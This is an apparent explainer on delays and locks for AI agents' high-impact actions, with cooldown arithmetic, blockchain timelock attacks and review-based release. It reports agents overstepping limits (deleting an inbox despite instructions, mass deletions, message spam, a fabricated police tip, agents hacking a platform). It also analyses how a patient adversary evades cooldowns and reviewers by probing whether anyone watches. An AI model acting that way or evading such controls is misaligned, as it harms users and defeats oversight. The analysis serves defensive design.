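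Soft deletion works only if an action can take visible effect and still be reversed. For example, a host can hide a deleted file without erasing it. Nobody can take back a text message once the recipient has read it, so the only way to keep the option of cancelling an action like that is to delay it before it takes effect.

### The steps of a hold

*Temporal Patterns*, a page of the Delegation Risk Framework, gives a detailed design for a hold. The framework, written mainly by Ozzie Gooen, collects ideas for limiting the risk of handing tasks to AI systems. The page calls its design a "cooling off period", but the wait comes before the action, so it is a hold, not a cooldown.

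The page's example is a request to delete a production database. The system classes the request as critical, sets a 24-hour wait, marks the action as pending and notifies the people concerned, who can cancel it during the wait. Only someone with higher authority can shorten the wait, and at least five minutes must remain. When the time is up, the action becomes ready, but it does not run until somebody gives a final confirmation. The system records every step.

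The length of the wait depends on what is at stake:

| Stakes | Wait | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 hours | Deleting data, changing keys or permissions |
| High | 4 hours | Large transactions, configuration changes |
| Medium | 1 hour | Changing user accounts, publishing content |
| Low | 15 minutes | Minor updates, notifications |
| Minimal | None | Reading data, logging |

Gooen writes in *About This Site* that these figures are illustrative, that the framework's recommendations are untested in production systems, and that it took a few days to write with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The framework is useful as a list of the parts a hold needs, but it isn't evidence that four hours is the right wait for a large payment.

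The final confirmation makes this design considerably stricter than Railway's, where the deletion goes ahead after 48 hours unless somebody objects. A notice that arrives on Friday afternoon and stays unread until Monday therefore gives no protection. An older Railway case shows the danger, although it didn't involve an agent. In *Deleted data*, the user willykleitinho knew that two volumes had a deletion date, forgot about it, and asked about them the next day, when they were already gone for good.

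If a held deletion needs a manager's confirmation, the data stays in place when the manager forgets to respond. The same rule would be a nuisance for refunds, because a customer would go unpaid whenever a manager forgot to confirm. The designer has to ask whether acting or not acting is the worse mistake when nobody responds. The shop could reasonably send held refunds by default and require confirmation for held deletions. Requiring confirmation turns the hold into human approval with a minimum wait.

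The agent also needs to know that its request is pending. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon deleted a Railway volume and received a reply that it had been deleted. The volume was only queued for deletion and still appeared in the list, so meirelon tried four more times before reporting a fault. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) also reported trying other ways to delete a volume, including attaching it to a temporary service and deleting that service. An agent could easily do the same, and its workarounds might be destructive too. Meirelon suggested changing the reply to "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would let an agent know that it has nothing left to do.

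Railway told alfer-svg that nobody could shorten the 48 hours. This removes a loophole but also delays people who are sure what they want. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not install a replacement service because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit.

### What a delay afterwards is good for

A hold delays every action, including the correct ones. If 99 refunds in 100 are right, a ten-minute hold makes 99 customers wait so that the shop has a chance to stop one payment. A cooldown lets an isolated refund through immediately and delays only refunds that come soon after another one. This is an advantage when an action is usually right and does limited harm when wrong.

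Cooldowns are most useful against harm that builds up through repetition. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave the open-source assistant OpenClaw access to a messaging app. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. One unwanted message would have been a minor annoyance. If the agent had been forced to wait a minute after each message, and Boyd had needed 15 minutes to shut it down, it could have sent only about 15 messages. A one-minute hold before each message would only have made each one a minute late, unless Boyd cancelled them in time.

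Harm also builds up when an agent retries a payment whose confirmation got lost, or when it tries to repair its own mistake. Abdelwahab says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, but an agent "tends to keep going" and sometimes makes things worse by trying to fix the first error. This is a host's general impression, given without figures. The PocketOS deletion is not an example of it, because the first destructive act did all the damage. If Abdelwahab is right, a cooldown is a suitable remedy. An agent that had just deployed faulty software could not then delete a database in an attempt to fix it. It would have to wait or ask a person, although the same lock would block a good repair unless the designer had exempted it.

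Another argument for waiting afterwards is that some mistakes become visible only after the action. If an agent waits an hour after deploying new software, real users have time to run into a fault before the agent deploys anything else. Waiting an hour before the deployment would help find the fault only if somebody tested the software during that time. The first action then serves as a trial, which makes sense only if the company can tolerate its failure.

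A cooldown depends on the number of tool calls, regardless of how much each call does. Willison (2026) reproduced a post by an OpenClaw user who had told the agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox. The user couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The screenshot shows the agent issuing one command after another while its owner asks what is going on, so a cooldown of a few minutes after the first batch could have given the user time to reach the computer. But a cooldown would treat the command that the agent labelled the "nuclear option" as one action, even though it was meant to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, apart from a list of messages to keep.

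*I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A cooldown would have stopped the agent after the first folder if it sent a separate command for each one, but would have been useless, as at PocketOS, if a single command deleted everything. A company that relies on a cooldown therefore also needs to limit how much a single command can do.

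### Matching the delay to the harm

The choice depends mainly on whether one action can do serious harm and whether somebody can easily reverse it. Recovering the data does not always reverse the harm. PocketOS recovered its database, but the rental firms still had to operate without it on Saturday.

It is best to start by making actions reversible where possible, because this reduces the need for a delay. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Soft deletion does both, since the customer sees the volume disappear at once but the permanent erasure happens later.

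Some actions need both delays. An agent that makes large payments needs a hold before each one, because even one payment to the wrong account is serious. It also needs a cooldown between requests, because otherwise it could queue fifty payments faster than anyone could check them.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from one action | No delay, but a quick way to undo it. Example: the agent takes the shop's website offline, and an employee can switch it back on at once. | Hold. Example: the PocketOS deletion, through an API that offered no undo. |
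| Harm that builds up over many actions | Cooldown. Example: an agent moves an inbox to the trash in batches. | Cooldown, with a hold as well if one action would already be serious. Example: the 500 messages from Boyd's agent need only the cooldown, while a series of large payments needs both. |

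## How long must the interval be, and what does it cost?

When harm builds up over many actions, a longer cooldown reduces how much can build up before somebody stops the agent, but it also delays or blocks more of the agent's correct work. We can calculate the size of both effects with simple arithmetic.

### How many harmful actions get through

Suppose the shop's agent misreads the returns policy at 10:00 and from then on issues a wrong refund whenever the lock allows. An employee switches it off at 12:45, so the stopping time is 165 minutes. With a one-hour cooldown, wrong refunds go out at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, and the next would have gone out at 13:00. In general, if D is the stopping time and T the cooldown, harmful actions can happen at 0, T, 2T and so on up to D. Their number is

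N = 1 + floor(D/T)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The 1 is the action that starts the first cooldown. With D at 165 minutes, a one-minute cooldown allows 166 wrong refunds, a one-hour cooldown allows 3, and a three-hour cooldown allows only the first.

This is the worst case, because it assumes the agent issues another wrong refund each time the lock opens. If late parcels turn up only twice a day, the agent makes about two mistakes a day with or without a one-hour lock.

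The formula also gives the minimum cooldown for a shop that can tolerate at most K wrong refunds, which must be longer than D/K. With a limit of three refunds and a stopping time of 165 minutes, the cooldown must be longer than 55 minutes. If the shop can tolerate only one, the cooldown must be longer than the stopping time. A one-hour cooldown is therefore a strong safeguard for a company that notices mistakes within ten minutes but a weak one if noticing them takes a week. Halving the stopping time reduces wrong refunds about as much as doubling the cooldown, without making customers wait longer.

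### How long it takes to notice

The PocketOS deletion came to light within ten minutes, but a mistake that breaks nothing can go unnoticed for far longer.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a police site that asks the public for information about open cases. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model submitted a made-up eyewitness account, and that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.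 The police had not known about the tip until then. They looked for it and found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this group of cases as minimal. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, who were also the people most likely to question it. The 72 days measure only how long detection took, since the test run had presumably ended long before, but they give an idea of how long an agent in regular use could repeat a mistake that nobody complains about. A hold would not have helped either, because even one lasting a week would have expired about two months before detection.

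Detection took 11 days when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main part of the attack to 8 July and an internal alert at OpenAI to 19 July.

The formula gives these worst cases for an agent that repeats a harmful action as often as the lock allows:

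| Stopping time | 1-minute cooldown | 1-hour cooldown | 3-hour cooldown | 1-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 165 minutes | 166 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 days | 15,841 | 265 | 89 | 12 |
| 72 days | 103,681 | 1,729 | 577 | 73 |

A company should not rely on its average stopping time when it sets the cooldown, because the slow cases do most of the damage. If a company catches nine out of ten kinds of mistake within ten minutes but the tenth only after 72 days, an agent with a one-hour cooldown can take one wrong action for each of the first nine kinds and 1,729 for the tenth, an average of about 174.

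A cooldown can also make the stopping time longer. Fifty identical refunds in a minute would look odd to almost any bank, but one an hour could pass for normal business. Suppose the shop's only alarm goes off at the fifth identical refund, and an employee then needs 15 minutes to switch the agent off. If the agent issues a refund every two seconds, the alarm sounds after 8 seconds, and another 450 refunds go out while the employee reacts. With a ten-minute cooldown, the alarm takes 40 minutes to sound, and only one more refund follows. The cooldown still helps a great deal, but only after the alarm, because the shop makes the first five wrong refunds either way. The shop would do better to lower the alarm's threshold when it introduces the cooldown, since a slower agent takes longer to set off the alarm.

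### What the lock costs

How many correct refunds the lock blocks depends on how often requests arrive and on what happens to a request that arrives too early.

Physicists met the same problem with radiation counters. After a Geiger counter registers a particle, it cannot register another for a short interval called the dead time. The formulas for how many particles it misses also apply to refunds refused during a cooldown, provided that refund requests arrive independently and at random times.

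Let n be the number of requests an hour, m the number of actions that go out, and T the cooldown in hours. In the simplest case, the gateway drops a request that arrives during the cooldown, and the request has no further effect. Each action locks the agent for T hours, so the agent spends a fraction mT of its time locked. During that time requests keep arriving at n an hour, and the gateway refuses nmT of them. Every request either goes out or meets a refusal, so n = m + nmT, which gives

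m = n / (1 + nT)

With ten requests an hour and a 30-minute cooldown, nT is 5 and m is 10/6, so the shop issues about 1.7 refunds an hour and turns away five customers in six.

The cost is much higher if each refused request restarts the clock. A request then gets through only if no other request has arrived in the preceding T hours. For random arrivals the chance of such a gap is e^(−nT), and so

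m = n · e^(−nT)

With the same ten requests an hour and 30-minute interval, this gives about 0.07 refunds an hour, or one every 15 hours. Refunds peak at 0.74 an hour, when requests arrive at a rate of 1/T, here two an hour. Above that rate, more requests produce fewer refunds. For the same reason, radiation counters of this type can read close to zero beside a very strong source, which makes them dangerous.

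The optional Dogwood condition makes refused requests restart the cooldown, which might discourage an agent that keeps trying. At ten requests an hour, it also cuts the number of refunds by a factor of about 25. The reduction is larger when customers ask again after a refusal, because each new attempt raises n.

The gateway could instead keep early requests in a queue and release one each time the lock opens. A 30-minute cooldown releases two an hour, so with ten arriving, the backlog grows by eight an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, 64 customers are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 32 hours. Even below the limit, waits can be long because requests sometimes arrive close together. When nT is less than 1, queueing theory gives an average wait of

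W = nT² / (2(1 − nT))

hours. At one request an hour this comes to 15 minutes, but at 1.8 an hour, only just under the limit, it is two and a quarter hours.

| Requests an hour | Actions an hour if the gateway drops early requests | Actions an hour if early requests restart the clock | Growth of the queue if early requests wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | None in the long run |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 1 an hour |
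| 10 | 1.7 | 0.07 | 8 an hour |
| 20 | 1.8 | Less than 0.001 | 18 an hour |

A queue loses no refunds, but it also stores the agent's mistakes. If the agent has misread the returns policy, the queue will hold wrong refunds along with correct ones, and the gateway will keep releasing them after someone switches the agent off. Whoever stops the agent has to stop the queue too, or the stopping time will last until the queue is empty.

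### Choosing a length

If the gateway drops requests that arrive during the cooldown, the share it refuses is nT/(1 + nT). A shop that gets ten requests an hour and accepts one refusal in ten can set a cooldown of at most 40 seconds, which would let through as many as 248 wrong refunds in 165 minutes. To keep that number down to three, the shop needs a cooldown of more than 55 minutes, which would refuse about nine requests in ten, so no length meets both limits.

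Whether a suitable length exists depends on how many ordinary requests arrive during one stopping time, which is n times D. To allow at most K harmful actions, T must be greater than D/K. To refuse at most a share f of requests, T must be no greater than f/(n(1 − f)). Both are possible only if

nD < K · f / (1 − f)

With three harmful actions and one refusal in ten, the right-hand side is one third, so ordinary requests must average fewer than one in every three stopping times. A busy refund desk far exceeds this limit. At ten requests an hour, a person or program would have to stop the agent within two minutes of its first mistake. A monitoring program might manage this, but a clerk who has to read and understand the alert probably would not.

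A cooldown can easily meet both conditions when the action is rare. For example, if an agent deploys software about twice a week and the company needs two hours to notice a fault and stop it, any cooldown between 40 minutes and about nine hours works. Cooldowns are therefore much better suited to deployments, large transfers and changes of access rights than to the everyday work of a customer-service agent.

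The shop can apply the cooldown to fewer refunds by raising the threshold for a high-impact action. If only one refund in a hundred is above $500, large refunds arrive once every ten hours on average. A one-hour cooldown on them then blocks about 9% and lets through at most three wrong ones in 165 minutes. The cooldown doesn't cover smaller refunds, so they need another limit, such as a daily cap on the total the agent may pay out.

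Narrowing the lock's scope also reduces refusals, but it protects the shop less. If forty copies of the agent share the ten requests an hour and each copy has its own 30-minute lock, each receives one request every four hours on average, and the gateway refuses 11% of requests instead of 83%. But if all forty make the same mistake, they can issue 240 wrong refunds in 165 minutes, compared with 6 under a single shared lock.

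These calculations give every refusal the same weight, and every harmful action the same weight. A shop might not mind making a customer wait half an hour for $20, but a half-hour delay by a hospital's medicine-ordering agent could do serious harm. A company can replace the counts with sums of money if it has those figures, but it first needs to know its own stopping time. It can measure this by planting a harmless error, such as a small refund to an account it owns, and timing how long its staff take to notice and switch the agent off.

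### When the lock blocks the repair

Delaying a request to undo an earlier action can do more harm than refusing many refunds. Suppose an agent deploys a new version of the shop's website at 10:00 and finds by 10:05 that customers cannot pay. Restoring the previous version takes a minute, but it also counts as a deployment. With a one-hour cooldown, the agent has to wait until 11:00, so a fault that could have lasted six minutes lasts about an hour. The nine-hour cooldown that seemed acceptable for rare deployments would stop customers from paying until 19:00.

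This limits the earlier conclusion that a longer cooldown is safer. Each extra minute reduces the number of further mistakes the agent can make, but it also prolongs any fault that only the agent can repair.

The simplest answer is to let people do the repairs. If the lock applies only to the agent, the shop's employees can restore the old version through their own accounts as soon as they learn of the fault. The agent then needs no exemption or new powers. But somebody has to be on duty, and companies often use agents to avoid that. The designer also has to check the lock's scope, because a lock on the whole website would keep the employees out too.

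A separate program could do the repair instead. Many companies already have software that monitors a new version for errors and restores the old one if there are too many. The agent cannot call this program, so it cannot use it to bypass the lock. However, the program only handles faults it can measure. It would detect that payments were failing, but not that the new version displayed the wrong prices.

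If neither is available, the designer can exempt repairs by the agent, as long as the agent does not decide what counts as a repair. The safest way is to exempt one narrow tool that takes no instructions from the agent. For example, a `restore_previous_version` tool could restore only the version that was running immediately before the last deployment. The gateway should also allow only one call per deployment, because repeated calls might take the system back step by step to a version from last year.

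Even this exception carries some risk. The previous version may contain a security hole that the new one was meant to close, and someone who has gained influence over the agent could have it restore the old version to reopen the hole. The new version may also have changed the format of the customer records, so that the old one can no longer read them. In the worst case, each deployment now comes with one unlocked action, so the agent could take six harmful actions in 165 minutes under a one-hour lock, rather than three. Three of the six can only return the website to a state it was in shortly before, which is much less risky than letting the agent freely choose three more actions. The added risk is probably worth accepting for a shop that loses all its sales while its website is broken.

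The gateway then needs a rule for how a repair affects the cooldown. If a repair restarts the cooldown, the agent has to wait longer because it fixed the problem, which gives a well-meaning agent a reason to delay the repair. If a repair ends the cooldown, an agent can deploy, restore and deploy again without a pause. It is better to leave the original cooldown running, so that after restoring the old version at 10:06 the agent still cannot deploy until 11:00.

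Refunds have no equivalent tool. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, paying the right one is a new refund with all the usual risks. Exempting corrected payments from the lock would allow the repeated payments it is meant to prevent. The designer can reasonably exempt an action that restores an earlier state, but should not exempt one that sends out something new, such as another payment, even if it seems helpful.

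Some jobs also consist of several high-impact steps. To move a database, an agent may have to disconnect the old copy and then connect the new one, and a lock between the two steps leaves the shop with no database connected. The designer can treat the whole move as one action, so that the lock starts only after the last step. The agent can then do more damage in a single action, so this should apply only to sequences that the designer has fixed in advance.

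### Triggering the lock on purpose

A lock that starts automatically gives outsiders a way to disable the agent. In the shop, anyone entitled to a refund can start the cooldown by asking for one. If a single lock covers the shop's bank account, a person with enough cheap purchases to return could keep the agent from refunding anybody else. With a 30-minute cooldown, 48 refunds would be enough to block it for a whole day. Lengthening the cooldown to protect the shop from its own agent makes this attack easier, because the attacker needs fewer refunds.

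The attacker has to get a request in before the other customers each time the lock opens. This is not difficult, because at ten genuine requests an hour, the next one arrives six minutes later on average. If refused requests restart the clock, the attacker can keep the lock closed without a valid claim.

Websites have had this problem for decades with account lockouts. To prevent password guessing, a site may lock an account after, say, five wrong attempts. Anyone who knows the username can then lock out the owner by typing five wrong passwords. If a company's usernames follow a pattern, the same person can lock out every employee.

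The digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), revised in 2025, require a service to disable a password or other means of login after at most 100 consecutive failures. A service may choose a lower limit, but even 100 guesses have little chance against a reasonably good password, and the high limit lets an owner mistype a password a few times without losing access. To make it harder for an attacker to lock the owner out, NIST suggests that a service require a test that automated programs tend to fail, impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to as much as an hour as failures increase, or accept attempts only from network addresses that the owner has used successfully before.

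Some of this applies to agents. The growing wait suggests a cooldown that is short after an isolated refund and lengthens if refunds continue. One return by a hostile customer would then delay other customers by only a few minutes. The rule about familiar addresses suggests treating customers separately. If the gateway keeps a lock for each customer as well as a looser one for the whole account, somebody who returns one cheap item after another will soon trigger a lock that affects nobody else.

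The high limit is less suitable for cooldowns. A website can permit 99 wrong passwords because a wrong password does no harm, but a wrong refund costs money, so the shop cannot let a hundred through before it reacts. In one respect, though, a plain cooldown is harder to abuse than a lockout, because it responds only to actions that the gateway has allowed, while anybody can produce the failures that trigger a lockout. To trigger a cooldown, an attacker needs a claim good enough for the agent to accept, and each accepted claim leaves a name and a payment record. That protection is another reason not to let refused requests restart the clock.

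Other safeguards for agents have a similar weakness. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can halt agents by overloading the AI models that check the agents' actions.

The shop still needs the looser lock on the whole account in case the agent repeats one mistake with customer after customer, but an attacker with many customer accounts can trigger it. Employees should therefore be able to issue refunds by hand while the lock is closed, and the shop should receive an alert when it closes unusually often. A person should then check the refunds, because the agent could be repeating an error or someone could be triggering the lock on purpose.

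## Can an adversary simply wait?

Unlike an attacker who triggers the lock to keep it closed, an adversary who wants a series of fraudulent refunds needs it open, and can wait for the timer to open it. If the agent sends a fraudulent refund at 10:00 under a ten-minute cooldown, it can send another at 10:10. It doesn't have to find a flaw in the gateway or persuade anyone, and it can know in advance when the lock will open.

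A human thief who has to wait may lose their nerve, run short of money or attract attention. Software can shut down and resume the same plan when the cooldown ends, whereas the stimulus to a neuron has often faded by the time the cell can fire again. If this objection is right, a cooldown slows a patient adversary but never stops one.

### How well agents wait

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, tested how well agents time their actions over several weeks. They collected news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards and replayed them on a simulated clock, so that an agent saw only what had been public at that moment. The eight tasks lasted from 14 to 62 simulated days. For most of that time an agent had nothing to do, and it had to arrange its own waking in one of three ways:

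- With the sleep tool, it named a duration and resumed when the time was up.
- With a watcher, it wrote a small program that waited or looked out for an event, and then woke the model if necessary.
- With a schedule, it woke at fixed times and could add further times, each with a note about its purpose.

The team ran eight fairly cheap models at least three times in each set-up. These are the best average scores on the four routine tasks, with the cheapest run where several tied:

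| Task | Length | Done correctly and on time | Model and method | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report three market prices every hour | 14 days | 100% | GPT-5.6 terra, watcher | $0.23 |
| Deliver a digest of popular posts every day | 30 days | 100% | GPT-5.6 terra, watcher | $0.27 |
| Meet a broker's deadlines of two to four hours | 14 days | 90% | Qwen3.7-plus, sleep tool | $5.56 |
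| Record company filings before the stock market next opens | 62 days | 85% | Qwen3.7-plus, schedule | $5.53 |

The agents did far worse when the right moment depended on an event they had to predict. On a task that required warning of a sudden price move before it began, the best average score was 16.8 out of 100. An agent waiting for a cooldown to end only needs to know the time, so it doesn't face this difficulty.

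The agents were also erratic. GPT-5.6 luna recorded 76% of the filings on time with a watcher but only 10% with the sleep tool. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 delivered its daily digests for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver the rest on the last day. Oversleeping does little to protect a shop, though, because an agent that comes back three weeks after a ten-minute lock has opened can still send its refund.

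None of these tasks contained a lock or a harmful goal. But the objection depends only on an agent being able to put a task aside for hours or days and resume it for very little money, and these tasks show that it can.

### What the interval is worth

The objection assumes that nothing happens while the agent waits. Suppose instead that people or programs review the agent's past actions, and that in each hour they have the same chance of catching the plan. Call the rate λ. In a very short time dt, the plan escapes with probability 1 − λ·dt. Multiplying these probabilities over k intervals of T hours each gives the chance that it survives them all:

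S = e^(−kλT)

If λ is 0.5 per hour, reviewers need two hours on average to catch the plan. With a four-hour cooldown, 13.5% of plans go undetected through one interval and 0.25% through three. If nobody reviews anything, λ is zero and every plan goes undetected, however long the cooldown.

| Average time to catch the plan | Survives one 4-hour interval | Survives three | Survives ten |
|---|---|---|---|
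| 2 hours | 13.5% | 0.25% | Less than 0.001% |
| 1 day | 85% | 61% | 19% |
| 1 week | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| Nobody is looking | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An adversary that acts every time the lock opens takes, on average,

1 / (1 − e^(−λT))

harmful actions before a reviewer catches it, including the first. With λ at 0.5 an hour, this comes to 12.5 actions under a ten-minute cooldown, 2.5 under a one-hour cooldown and 1.2 under a four-hour one. The interval is therefore worth what people and programs do during it.

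Assuming a constant λ overstates how well the lock works, because an adversary can choose when to act. Suppose the shop's reviewers work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. If the agent sends a fraudulent refund at 17:00 on Friday, nobody reviews it during a four-hour cooldown, or even a two-day one. The shop could count only working hours, so that the four-hour lock opens at 13:00 on Monday and the survival rate returns to 13.5%. But then a customer with a genuine claim on Friday evening has to wait until Monday afternoon.

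Some plans may also look so ordinary that no reviewer would ever recognise them. If these make up a share q of all plans, the overall survival rate is

S = q + (1 − q) · e^(−kλT)

With q at 10%, three four-hour intervals leave 10.2%, and more intervals cannot bring it below 10%. A capable adversary would look for plans of this kind, so a longer wait cannot replace better review.

### The Beanstalk attack

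Some of the best-documented cases of adversaries waiting out a delay come from blockchains, which are shared public records on which programs can hold and move money. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) controls such a program through votes, which members usually get by owning tokens. Once a proposal passes, the program can carry it out automatically, so many DAOs use a timelock, a delay between the vote and the action.

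Beanstalk was a blockchain project that issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Its emergency procedure let a proposal take effect early if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals, which were on the public record for a day. One offered $250,000 to Ukraine's official donation address, and the other would send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker.

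At about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave the attacker 79% of the votes. In the same transaction, the attacker carried out both proposals, took the funds and repaid the loan. The security firm Halborn puts the theft at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, gives a loss of about $77 million in assets other than Beanstalk's own currency. *Hack Analysis*, a post-mortem by the security analyst gmhacker.eth, confirms the one-day gap between the proposals and the theft, and adds that the developers destroyed the rest of what the attacker had taken.

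Halborn writes that the one-day delay was meant to give people time to prevent such an attack, but that the proposal "apparently went unnoticed". According to Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the harmful proposal pointed to an address that held no code when the attacker submitted it, so even an alert reader could not have seen what it would do. People had good reason to refuse it on that ground alone.

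The delay also came too early. Beanstalk counted votes at execution, so the attacker did not need the two-thirds majority until the one-day delay had ended, and anyone who checked before then would have seen little support for the proposal. Requiring the majority to last for a day would have made the flash loan useless, because the attacker had to repay it immediately. A hold on an agent's action should likewise start only after the last approval or change that the action depends on.

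### Delays that gave people time

Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) compares two similar attacks from 2026. On 30 June, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer most of Bonk DAO's treasury and bought about $4.1 million worth of tokens to pass it. No timelock followed the five-day vote, and on 6 July the attacker took about $20.5 million and got the tokens back. Earlier that year, another attacker had proposed replacing the code behind hyUSD, a dormant token on the Reserve platform. A monitoring system alerted Reserve's developers when the proposal appeared, and they warned the token holders, who gathered enough votes to defeat it. The attacker withdrew within 24 hours.

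Hypernative sells the monitoring system that Reserve used, so it has a reason to credit the alert. It says nothing flagged the Bonk proposal in six days, yet by its own figures some holders voted against it. They had about 710 million tokens against the attacker's 882 billion. Those voters may well have recognised the danger, but they had too few tokens to stop the proposal.

Other cases support the value of a delay without depending on that firm. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that an attacker hid a proposal to seize a $3.1 million treasury. The project's team found it two days later and stopped it before it passed. Faridi's *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance detected a suspicious proposal against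 a treasury of about $1.2 million with less than 48 hours left. A one-day delay starting when the Yam proposal appeared would have ended before the team noticed it.

An adversary can also find out whether anybody is watching. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), describes how someone did this to Synthetify, whose DAO had been inactive for months. The attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months, each with a seven-day vote, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a proposal containing malicious code and emptied the treasury in October 2023. In the formula's terms, the attacker had estimated λ to be about zero. An agent could do the same with a series of small, slightly odd refunds, so reviewers should ask about oddities even when the sums are trivial.

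Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that a timelock does not itself prevent a harmful action. It is most useful when people can detect the problem and someone has the authority to cancel the action. They add that a long delay also slows corrections. Moonwell, a lending platform, had this problem in 2026 when a faulty update priced a token at about $1.12 instead of $2,200. The Defiant reports that contributors caught the error in four minutes and limited further use of the token, but that correcting the price took a five-day vote and timelock.

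### Release after a review

The most direct reply to the objection is to open the lock only after someone has reviewed the last action. An agent then gains nothing by waiting, whereas a timer would open the lock even if nobody had reviewed the action.

A reviewer can still miss a harmful plan. If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful plans, 20% get through one review and 0.8% get through three, as long as the reviews are independent. If the same reviewer makes the same mistake each time, 20% still get through all three. A reviewer who approves plans without reading them is no better than a timer, and may be worse if they approve before the timer would have run out.

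Reviews take staff time. At ten refunds an hour and five minutes per review, one employee would spend 50 minutes of every hour reviewing. For an agent that deploys software twice a week, an hour's review each time would take only two hours a week. The agent also stops when the reviewer is ill or asleep. The company could keep a minimum wait as well, so that a hurried approval cannot open the lock before the effects of the last action have had time to appear.

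### Checking again at release

A system may carry out something other than what its reviewers approved. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that it closely resembled an earlier accepted proposal but included a self-destruct feature. After the vote, the attacker used this feature to destroy the approved code and replaced it with malicious code.

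The same thing could happen to an agent's held payment. Suppose an employee approves a payment to "the account on file for supplier 14", and someone changes that account during the hold. To catch the change, the gateway should record the account number at approval and check it again just before sending the money. For a program the agent wants to run, the gateway can store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

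This check is easy to run but creates extra work, because even an honest correction to the account number needs a new approval. It does not help if the reviewer missed something harmful in the original. At Tornado Cash, comparing the code would have revealed the swap, but the self-destruct feature was already in the code that reviewers could read before the vote. A plain cooldown has no pending action to recheck, so the gateway can only judge the next request afresh, using whatever people have learned since the last one.

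### Longer waits after repeated use

The growing waits that NIST suggests for failed logins can also make patience more expensive. If each cooldown lasts twice as long as the one before, k intervals take T(2^k − 1) hours instead of kT. Starting from ten minutes, with λ at 0.5 an hour, the difference soon becomes large:

| Intervals | Fixed cooldown: total wait | Plan survives | Doubling cooldown: total wait | Plan survives |
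|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | 78% | 70 minutes | 56% |
| 6 | 1 hour | 61% | 10.5 hours | 0.5% |
| 9 | 1.5 hours | 47% | 85 hours | Less than 0.001% |

Doubling the wait hardly slows the first few refunds, but an honest agent would have to wait three and a half days in total before its tenth. The shop therefore needs a rule for resetting the wait to ten minutes. If the wait resets after a day without refunds, an adversary can avoid the longer waits by sending one fraudulent refund a day. Resetting only after a review prevents this but again takes staff time. If nobody is checking the refunds, doubling the wait only postpones the harm.

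### A limit on unreviewed actions

Waiting does not help an adversary get past a limit that counts actions instead of hours. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before it needs human supervision. Osogami is concerned about catastrophic risk from agents that plan over long periods. Many rules are based on the computing power used to train a model, which Osogami argues misses abilities that come from computation while the agent is running. An agent's actions are also easy to record, whereas the state of the world is too complex to monitor in full.

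Osogami sets the limit by extending it gradually. If experience shows that all sequences of, say, 19 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of 20 should carry low risk, and regulators can allow them. A developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could include only actions with outside effects, not internal reasoning. For several agents working together, it would cover their combined actions.

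The argument is weakest at the step from 19 to 20. A plan may consist of 19 harmless steps and a twentieth that does the damage, so a good record at 19 is little evidence that 20 is safe. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, and argues only that longer sequences allow more dangerous outcomes. The proposal also has no solution for agents that cooperate without explicit coordination. One suggested way to enforce the limit is for the agent to count its own actions and shut itself down. That would be a poor choice against an adversary, but a gateway can keep the count instead.

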